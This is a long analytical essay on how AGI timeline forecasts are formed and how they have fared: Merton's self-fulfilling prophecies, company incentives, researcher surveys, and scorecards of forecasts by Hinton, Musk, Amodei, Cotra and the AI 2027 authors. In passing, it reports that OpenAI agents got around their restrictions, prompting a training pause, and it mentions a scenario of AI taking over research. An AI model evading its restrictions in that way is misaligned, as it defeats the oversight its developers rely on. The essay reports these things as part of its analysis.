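In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton named this kind of forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it will fail and withdraw their money. Belief alone can't make a machine work, so sociologists who study technology ask what belief can contribute.

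Harro van Lente described one mechanism in his 1993 doctoral thesis. Researchers promise that a new technology will be useful. If funders accept the promise, they pay for the work and expect results, so the researchers must deliver what they had only suggested was possible. Other laboratories see the money and join in for fear of being left behind. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a collection of studies of this process. According to *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003), expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, because investors must keep paying before anyone has shown that it is useful.

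A forecast of AGI can come true because it attracts investment. Suppose AGI needs $2 trillion of research and companies spend $100 billion a year, so it would take twenty years. If a forecast of ten years persuades investors to double that spending, AGI will take ten years, and a forecast that would otherwise have been wrong will be correct. But if AGI depends on an idea that more funding can't produce, the extra spending won't make it arrive sooner.

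Japan's Fifth Generation project attracted money with a promise it did not keep. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. The United States and Britain answered with large programmes of their own, partly because they feared that Japan would succeed. None of the three programmes produced such a machine.

Van Lente's later review, *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, points out that formal forecasts are only a small part of what people hear about the future. An AI researcher who answers a survey has already heard dates from executives, journalists and colleagues. So if a survey and an executive's speech give similar dates, they are not fully independent evidence.

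### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who led research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component had been doubling every year and had reached about 64. He extended the trend for ten years and got about 65,000 components in 1975. That year, he changed the doubling time to two years.

By the 1990s chip makers were using Moore's law as a timetable. A new generation of chips needs optical equipment, chemicals and testing machines from many suppliers, and a supplier that is ready two years early or two years late will have no customers. The Semiconductor Industry Association therefore published roadmaps with Moore's law as their baseline, as Sarma and colleagues describe. Engineers started from the chip they expected in a given year and worked out what each supplier would have to provide. Moore said in 1996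 that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace.

The prophecy can't explain all of the progress, since computing power per dollar had grown exponentially for decades before Moore's article. And although the shared forecast helped companies coordinate their work, keeping to the timetable became much harder and more expensive. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Most manufacturers stopped competing to make the most advanced chips, and the industry ended its roadmap in 2016.

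Nobody can write a roadmap of this kind for AGI, because nobody knows what parts it needs. The nearest equivalent is the "scaling laws" that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, which describe how a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as its size, training data and computing power increase. A company can use that curve to plan a data centre, but not to predict when AGI will arrive, because the curve doesn't show how low the error must be before a system can do a person's job.

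### What companies gain from an early date

A forecast that AGI will arrive soon makes an AI company more valuable to anyone who believes the forecast. Suppose an investor thinks AGI would make a company worth $5 trillion, and wants a return of 15% a year. If AGI is twenty years away, the company is worth 5 ÷ 1.15²⁰, or about $0.3 trillion, today. If AGI is five years away, it is worth about $2.5 trillion, eight times as much. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that in 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion to pursue AGI, at a valuation of $300 billion. Early dates also help with hiring, since a researcher who expects AGI within five years has a strong reason to join a company trying to build it.

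Forecasts also affect regulation. In May 2023, Altman warned the US Senate about the dangers of AGI and supported licences for the most powerful systems. Marc Andreessen replied that chief executives who asked for regulation stood to profit from a cartel of approved companies, protected from competition by start-ups. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so he had an interest in the outcome too.

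Governments use AGI forecasts to justify spending to compete with rival countries. Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres that President Trump endorsed in 2025, drew support as a way to stay ahead of China.

### AGI as a contract term

The definition of AGI had direct financial consequences in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI stated on its website that its board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. OpenAI could therefore gain by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would gain from a delay.

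The companies reportedly also agreed on a financial test for AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves cites a 2024 press report that they would count AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. The contract is not public, so this figure is second-hand. Under such a test, even a narrow system could count as AGI if it were profitable enough. OpenAI was making large losses, so the test would have put AGI years away, however capable its models were.

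In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. By September 2026, as Brockman told reporters, the term no longer had any contractual effect. This history shows that an executive who talks about "reaching AGI" may have in mind a legal or financial threshold that listeners don't know about. It doesn't show that anyone at either company changed a public forecast to suit the contract.

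### The race to be first

Fisher and Severini argue that believing AGI is inevitable can help make it so. If a company's leaders think that someone will certainly build AGI, and that the first to do so will gain a lasting advantage, they have a strong reason to hurry. Their rivals see them hurry and do the same. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Fisher and Severini trace the idea to Vinge's argument about competition.

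The argument depends on the lasting advantage as much as on inevitability. If rivals could copy an AGI within a few months, building it first would bring little reward, and a company that thought AGI was coming anyway could save its money and wait. The argument also applies only if AGI is technically possible with the resources a race would bring.

The history of the atomic bomb shows that people can race against a rival who isn't racing. Fear of a German bomb started the American project and led many physicists to join it. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, but the American project continued until it produced one.

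### "Deep hype"

Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for exaggerated promises about a distant transformation of civilisation. Ordinary hype concerns a product and usually collapses if the product disappoints. Deep hype can last much longer because so much about the technology is uncertain. Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty about AGI, including its definition, uses, date and economic value. A company that promises AGI can change what it says AGI is for, whereas one that promises better insulin would struggle to hide a failure. Both fear and hope keep people interested, since a chief executive who warns of extinction appears to be a responsible guardian of the technology.

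This is a plausible account of why enthusiasm for AGI has survived so many missed dates, but Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't test it. The paper claims that changing timelines "often reflect funding cycles" but doesn't check this by comparing the dates of forecasts with the dates of funding rounds. It also relies on selected statements by famous people and treats AGI as technically infeasible, which is disputed.

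The theory also fits almost any forecast, because an early date creates urgency, a late one avoids accountability, and both optimism and pessimism attract attention. We therefore can't use it to identify which forecasts are exaggerated. Some of the forecasts in the paper are also easy to check. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in 2011 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and Hassabis said in 2025 that it would begin to happen in 2030.

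### Why do company leaders expect AGI so soon?

The heads of AI companies usually give earlier dates for AGI than academics do. These executives may be trying to sell something, they may have chosen this work because they already believed AGI was near, or they may know more than outsiders. Each explanation leads to some predictions that the others do not.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
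|---|---|
| Salesmanship | Leaders give later dates in private than in public. Their public dates move earlier before they raise money |
| Self-selection | People expected AGI early before they joined a company, and their dates change little when they join or leave |
| Better information | Recruits change their dates after seeing unreleased systems. Insiders forecast the next year or two better than outsiders do |

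Self-selection can have a large effect without any dishonesty or secret knowledge. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI within ten years. If half of them join a company that is trying to build it, and 10% of the other 800 do, the company gets 100 believers and 80 doubters. Believers then make up 56% of its staff, compared with 20% of the field. Legg fits this explanation, because in 2023, long after Google had bought DeepMind, he was still giving the same odds for 2028.

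Nobody has published a systematic comparison of what executives say about AGI in public and in private, which would be the best test of whether their forecasts are sales pitches. Some people have kept predicting that AGI will arrive soon after giving up their financial reason to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. He then led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. His case counts against the idea that early dates are only a sales pitch, but he was an employee, not a chief executive responsible for raising money.

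Company leaders have better information about their own unreleased models. This helps them forecast the next year, but it is a weaker reason for their forecasts to differ from outsiders' by a decade or more, since the public usually sees the same models within months. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree widely about timelines, so inside information isn't enough to determine when AGI will arrive.

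Companies can also influence the evidence that outsiders use. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. According to Sarma and colleagues, outside testers often get much lower scores than developers report. Forecasters who rely on published scores can repeat a company's exaggeration even if they have no stake in the company.

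### The 2026 calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. These statements are some evidence against a simple version of the salesmanship explanation, because people who only want to sell their product don't usually propose developing it more slowly.

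AI companies' warnings and calls for a slowdown are weak evidence of sincere fear, because they can also serve the companies' interests. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and a slowdown that applied to everyone could protect the leading companies from competitors. The evaluators were the only measure Anthropic committed to regardless of what other companies did. This fits Andreessen's suspicion of a cartel, but it also fits sincere fear, since a company that believes it is in a race would want everyone to slow down and would be afraid to do so alone.

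Actions that cost money are better evidence. In the same month, OpenAI paused much of the training of its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. These decisions followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents had got around their restrictions, and a company that expected AGI in 2060 would have had the same reason to stop. The decisions suggest that OpenAI's managers took the dangers of their current systems seriously, but they are weak evidence of when the managers really expect AGI.

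A slowdown would also make early forecasts less likely to come true, unless their authors had already allowed for one.

### Critics and forecasters have interests too

Sceptics can also gain from their opinions. Gary Marcus is well known largely for his criticism of claims about AI, and would lose some of his reputation if AGI arrived soon. While LeCun worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on language models, he argued that they could not reach human-level intelligence, so money was not an obvious motive. He has since left to found a company based on a different approach, and the same argument now helps his business.

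A scholar can be attached to a method without earning anything from it. Theodore Modis, who used S-curves to argue against Kurzweil, once wrote that he had probably fitted more of them than anyone else in history. In 2005 he fitted one to the growth of internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini point out that the American figure is now about 92%. (Modis had warned that the forecast was only illustrative.)

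Academics who study AI from outside the field tend to recommend more of their own kind of work. Fisher and Severini, both political scientists, want more political theorists, philosophers and historians in the debate. Belsunces Gonçalves wants to contribute to "hype studies", a field that depends on there being hype. Recommendations that serve the people making them can still be right, and the same standard should apply to an AI company's call for more computing power.

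Safety organisations depend on donors who think AI is dangerous, and would find it harder to raise money if most people expected AGI in 2150. Many also have close ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of the research on forecasting, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, so they can make the same mistakes. Kokotajlo gave up one financial interest when he left OpenAI, but he now leads a forecasting organisation that would lose influence if its early dates looked foolish.

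Forecasters who publish precise probabilities have an interest in being right, because others can score their forecasts, but this interest is much weaker when the forecasts are about events decades away.

### What 4,000 researchers told a survey

Most AI researchers never give a public date for AGI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked in *What are AI researchers worried about?* whether the few people who dominate the debate represent the rest. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take a survey, which they believe is the largest of its kind, and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% matches the number of people who started the survey, but only 5.3% of those invited finished it.

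The survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Another 5% named hype. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that public debate exaggerates the extreme promises and threats and that most researchers see AI as a more normal technology.

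They inferred this without asking researchers whether public debate reflected their views. The 3% also depends on how they sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%), unspecified safety fears (2%) and loss of human agency (1%) separately. Adding all of these to the 3% would give at most about 12%. People can also have worries besides their greatest one. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Someone who believes that could still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

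O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to predict such events at all, and for running its surveys as an organisation concerned with existential risk. Their own approach also has a weakness, because a question about a single worry can't show how likely people think the other dangers are.

Of the researchers surveyed, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The survey did not define AGI or give a date, so a researcher who expected it in 300 years could agree. Those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This fits Fisher and Severini's argument about belief and haste, although enthusiasm for AI could also cause both opinions. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who thought AGI inevitable, compared with 10% of those who did not.

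Hype was the main worry of 7% of people in companies and 4% of researchers elsewhere. But the survey covered companies of every kind, and people who build the most advanced models may think differently. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Several company leaders were basing their early dates for AGI on the expectation that scaling would produce it.

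O'Donovan and colleagues explain the gap between researchers and public figures with an idea from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. In his study of nuclear missile guidance systems, MacKenzie found that the engineers who built them had more doubts about their accuracy than officials one step removed, who trusted what they were told. He called the officials' low level of doubt the "certainty trough". By analogy, a chief executive or investor might be surer of AGI than the people who train the models. The survey can't confirm this, because it did not compare researchers with executives or measure how closely each person worked with advanced models.

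## How have AI forecasts made since 2016 turned out?

The target dates of many AI forecasts made since 2016 have now passed. Most of these forecasts concern something narrower than AGI, such as a test score, a company's revenue or the future of one profession. The table lists some of the best known.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Hospitals still train and hire radiologists | Too fast |
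| AI researchers, 2016 | AI folds laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022 | Not by 2023 | Too fast |
| AI researchers, 2016 | AI equals the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition by about 2050 | 2025 | About 25 years too slow |
| Paid forecasters, 2021 | 12.7% on the MATH test by June 2022 | 50.3% | Too slow |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of a mathematics olympiad gold medal by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
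| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest person, "probably" in 2025 | Not on the usual view | Too fast |
| 421 survey respondents, for 2025 | 40% on the FrontierMath test | 40.7% | Accurate |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Over 80% at his own company in May 2026 | Too fast |
| AI experts, late 2025 | 14% on hard programming problems by the end of 2026 | 33% within weeks | Too slow |

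### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started a forecasting contest in August 2021. He recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and offered $5,000 in prizes for each question. They predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the tests were MATH, which contains problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice questions from exams at high-school to postgraduate level. The other two involved recognising actions in short videos and classifying pictures altered to fool the system.

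In 2021 the best system solved 6.9% of the problems in the MATH benchmark. Forecasters expected this to rise to 12.7% by June 2022, but it rose to 50.3%, according to *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022). On the MMLU benchmark they expected 57.1%, and the best system scored about 68%. Both results fell outside the ranges the forecasters had given a 90% chance. Progress on video recognition was also somewhat faster than they expected, but progress on recognizing altered images was slower.

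The MATH error was so large because Google happened to announce its Minerva model's score of 50.3% on the day the question closed. If Google had waited until 1 July, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, so their forecasts for the following years would still have been wrong.

Steinhardt considered whether his forecasters had been careless. He had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be higher than 50.3% by then. Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were too bold.

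Some forecasters did much better a year later. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the MATH score had risen to 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU score was slightly above his median forecast for that benchmark. The public forecasts on Metaculus were about as good as his. The Hypermind forecasters again badly underestimated the MMLU score, although they made their predictions a month after he published his.

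### The AI Impacts milestones

In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, as well as when it would reach HLMI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with events six years later and judged the researchers "just right" overall, though their forecasts included large errors in opposite directions. The median researcher expected AI to write a good high-school essay in about 2026, and ChatGPT could do it in 2022. The researchers also expected a machine to beat people at the video game *Angry Birds* by about 2019 and to fold laundry by about 2022, but neither had happened when Asterisk checked.

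The largest known error was in mathematics. Researchers predicted that AI would succeed in the Putnam competition, a very difficult exam for American and Canadian undergraduates, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90.

AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 may contain a larger error. The median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Millennium Prize problem of whether the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids always have smooth solutions. If the proof is correct, the forecast was 28 years too late. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the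 prizes, requires at least two years of scrutiny after publication.

Experts who answered a year later were more hopeful. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives their median estimate as a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped found, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to predict threats to humanity and nearer events, and to try to change one another's minds. By 2025, the institute could grade 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that followed.

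| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have given about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But better language models helped with all four, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the experts had expected the olympiad gold medal in 2030.

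Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology and expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend.

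The institute found almost no connection between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about catastrophes by 2100, so the experts' smaller errors on the benchmarks give little reason to trust their long-range AI forecasts more. The next large group of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

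### The institute's expert panel

At the end of 2025 the institute asked the 339 experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to forecast how well AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming-contest problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

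That result covers only 15 hard problems, as a reader of the post pointed out, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts still underestimated what a single system would do, but AI's overall progress was smaller than the increase in individual models' scores.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest AI "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would measure by the end of the year. A time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long human experts take, that an AI completes 80% of the time. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude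 Mythos.

Panel members have underestimated progress, and they have also changed their minds about how much AI will matter. In 2025 the most common view among superforecasters was that AI would matter about as much by 2040 as a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards. Nine months later, most commonly, they expected it to be a "technology of the century" such as electricity. But experts and superforecasters both still expected a long wait for AGI, which the survey defined as outperforming nearly all professionals at non-physical work for at most five times the cost. If AGI arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

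The panel's results can also be misreported. In the first survey, the institute asked members how the panel would later judge the speed of AI progress, but described their answers as the members' own probabilities for slow or rapid progress. The institute corrected this after a reader complained, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Forecasts for 2025

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI's abilities often emerge faster than experts expect. However, respondents to a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, did not on the whole underestimate progress in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, grades their answers in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The respondents already expected fast progress. Most of the 421 had worked on or studied AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

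| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
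| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The largest error was about money. The starting figure was a few months old, which explains some of the error, but even respondents who tripled an up-to-date figure would have predicted only about $19 billion. Respondents also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. A person can reasonably predict both that AI will get high test scores and that AGI is far off if she thinks the tests leave out most of what people do at work.

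### Hinton, Musk and Amodei

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Hinton's forecast about radiologists was nearly right if it covered only the analysis of images. In 2020 a Google system was more accurate than six radiologists at finding breast cancer in a set of X-rays. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, examine unusual cases and talk to other doctors. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had been thinking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing. The five years he first gave ended in 2021, and the ten years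 he allowed at most ended in 2026. Hospitals that had followed his advice to stop training radiologists would now be short of them.

Unlike many of Musk's forecasts, the one he made in April 2024 included a definition. He said that if AGI means AI "smarter than the smartest human", it was "probably next year, within two years". The two years ended in April 2026. Unless we accept Musk's own announcements that the singularity and superintelligence have arrived, he was wrong by at least a year about the date he called probable, and the error is still growing. In 2020 he had told the *New York Times* that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years.

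Amodei made his best-known forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He said that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that within twelve months it might write essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant. In October 2025 he claimed that the forecast had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers. But in June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May. That suggests his forecast was at least eight months too early even for his own company, unless he and Anthropic counted code differently. Anthropic adopted AI much sooner than most employers, so the forecast was further off for software in general.

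His mistake was much smaller than Musk's or Hinton's. In early 2025 many programmers thought 90% was absurd, and a forecast that AI would write only a fifth of Anthropic's code by May 2026 would have been further from the truth than his.

### Cotra's biological anchors

A forecast from an explicit model is easier to learn from because people can check its parts before the predicted date. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy used such a model to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI (AI with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's).

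Cotra began with the computation that training would require using the methods of 2020. She compared it with several quantities from biology, which she called anchors. One was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, roughly 10²⁴ operations. Another was the computation performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Most of her anchors lay between these two, and she weighted each by how plausible she found it.

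She then estimated how quickly the required amount would become affordable:

- Better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years.
- The computation a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years.
- The largest training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and its cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of American economic output.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report "Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors" assigned probabilities to different amounts of computation that training a transformative AI might require. The chance of transformative AI by a given year was the total probability of the amounts that somebody could afford by then. Her median was around 2050.

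Suppose that in 2025 the required computation was still 100 million times what anyone could afford. Over ten years, spending would grow 32-fold and computing would become 16 times cheaper. Better methods would also reduce the computation needed 16-fold, if they halve it every two and a half years. Together, these give a factor of about 8,000 a decade, so the gap would close in about 2045. But researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, better methods alone would reduce the requirement about 33,000-fold in a decade and the gap would close in about 2036, so an error in this one input can move the date by nine years.

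Cotra's assumption about spending has been roughly right so far, but methods seem to have improved much faster than she assumed. The childhood anchor, to which she gave little weight, has done badly if taken literally. GPT-4's training used about twenty times as much computation as that anchor requires, but did not cause change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

Nobody has been able to check her central assumption that enough computation will produce transformative AI. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that we can learn almost nothing from the computation in brains and evolution about how much an entirely different kind of system would need.

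In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Language models had improved faster than she expected, and she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about the rest. That is a somewhat lower bar than she had used before, so faster progress explains only part of the change. She has also done well on short forecasts, finishing third of the 421 people in the survey for 2025.

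### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, the first major milestone comes in March 2027, when a fictional company builds a "superhuman coder". This system does all the programming for AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineers. Many of these systems speed up research, and superintelligence follows around the end of that year.

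The group got the date for the coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons and estimating how long it would take to get from high test scores to useful work in a real company. In one version of the calculation, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

This assumption can move the forecast by more than a year. Suppose that in March 2025 an AI can do 15-minute tasks, and that a superhuman coder must do tasks that take a person a month of work, or about 167 hours. The task length must then double about 9.4 times. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, the AI gets there after 42 months, in September 2028. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it gets there after about 28 months, in July 2027.

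The shrinking doubling times also make the curve reach infinity after 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, for the same reason that von Foerster's population curve did. The blogger titotal pointed out in June 2025 that this happens however short the starting time horizon is, so the model depended much less on AI's present abilities than readers might have thought. Kokotajlo and his colleagues answered that an AI able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, so the curve had to bend upward at some point. This is a reason to expect acceleration eventually, but not a basis for predicting when it will begin or how strong it will be.

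When Kokotajlo and his co-authors published the scenario, they described 2027 as the most likely year, not as their median. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and some of his co-authors gave later dates. Early in 2026 they compared the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 with events and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites the group's later estimate of 70–90%. At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive between mid-2027 and early 2028.

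The authors had meanwhile changed their dates in both directions. In December 2025 they published a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than their earlier one, mainly because they expected less help from AI before that point. In April 2026, after METR's time horizons had grown quickly, they moved the date earlier again. The intelligence explosion in the second half of the scenario remains untested. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project invites the public to predict, among other things, how much AI will speed up research, which should be an early test of that part of the scenario.

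### Metaculus and later dates

Metaculus forecasters have also moved their dates later. Sarma and colleagues describe how the expected wait on the site's AGI questions fell from about fifty years to about five by 2025. On the question about the "first general AI system", the median date moved from about 2031 at the start of 2025 to October 2032 by July 2026. The expected wait therefore stayed at about six years over those eighteen months, while AI test scores exceeded most forecasts.

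The question's rules partly explain this. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from its written instructions. Better scores in mathematics do not bring a system much closer to assembling the car. Someone who thinks of AGI as software could therefore expect it years before the Metaculus date without disagreeing with its forecasters.

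### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic. He suggests that a reader who expected company leaders' six-month forecasts to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well.

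Todd also graded his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, though those two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems in the test between those dates. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like Navier–Stokes by the end of 2027. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon, forecasting six hours by the end of 2026 when most people expected three.

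He gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he assumed that it would partly return to its older, slower trend. He also misjudged progress on hard tests, where a score that doubles from 2% to 4% may next double to 8% rather than rise to 6%.

Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a scorecard from an anonymous blog, gives nearly the opposite impression. Of the five predictions it lists from Altman, Amodei, Musk and the industry in general, it counts three as failures and none as clear successes. Its list hardly overlaps with Todd's. The blog chose bold claims by people who sell AI, while most of Todd's comparisons are with numerical forecasts from surveys.

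### Early-resolution bias

Todd checked many forecasts before they were due, which can make forecasters look too slow even if they are not. Suppose people predict 100 achievements for the end of 2030, and half will happen earlier and half later. If 20 have happened by October 2026, a reviewer at that point will find 20 forecasts that were too slow and none that were too fast, because the reviewer can't identify the ones that were too fast until 2031.

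The forecasts of FrontierMath scores were too low regardless of this bias. The questions were about the best score so far, which can't fall, so a forecast of 32% was already too low once AI had reached 40%. The bias does affect the count of forecasts that were too slow versus too fast.

To avoid this bias, we can use only questions whose fixed date has passed. In Steinhardt's first round, forecasters underestimated progress on three of the four tests. In the 2022 tournament, the olympiad question resolved early, but the other three benchmark questions had fixed dates in 2024. On those three, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 12%, and experts 30%. So the bias cannot explain why forecasters underestimated test scores between 2021 and 2024. The errors were smaller in the survey for 2025, where every date had also passed. Respondents were well below the result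 on two of the five tests, slightly above it on one and almost exactly right on two.

Few of the forecasts in Todd's comparison had come due when he wrote. One that had was the share of work tasks that people would do with AI's help by the end of 2025. Most forecasters said 4%, and the actual share was 5.7%. Todd acknowledges that his forecast of $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. His claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is well supported for test scores, but nobody will know for several years whether it also holds for forecasts of AI's wider effects.

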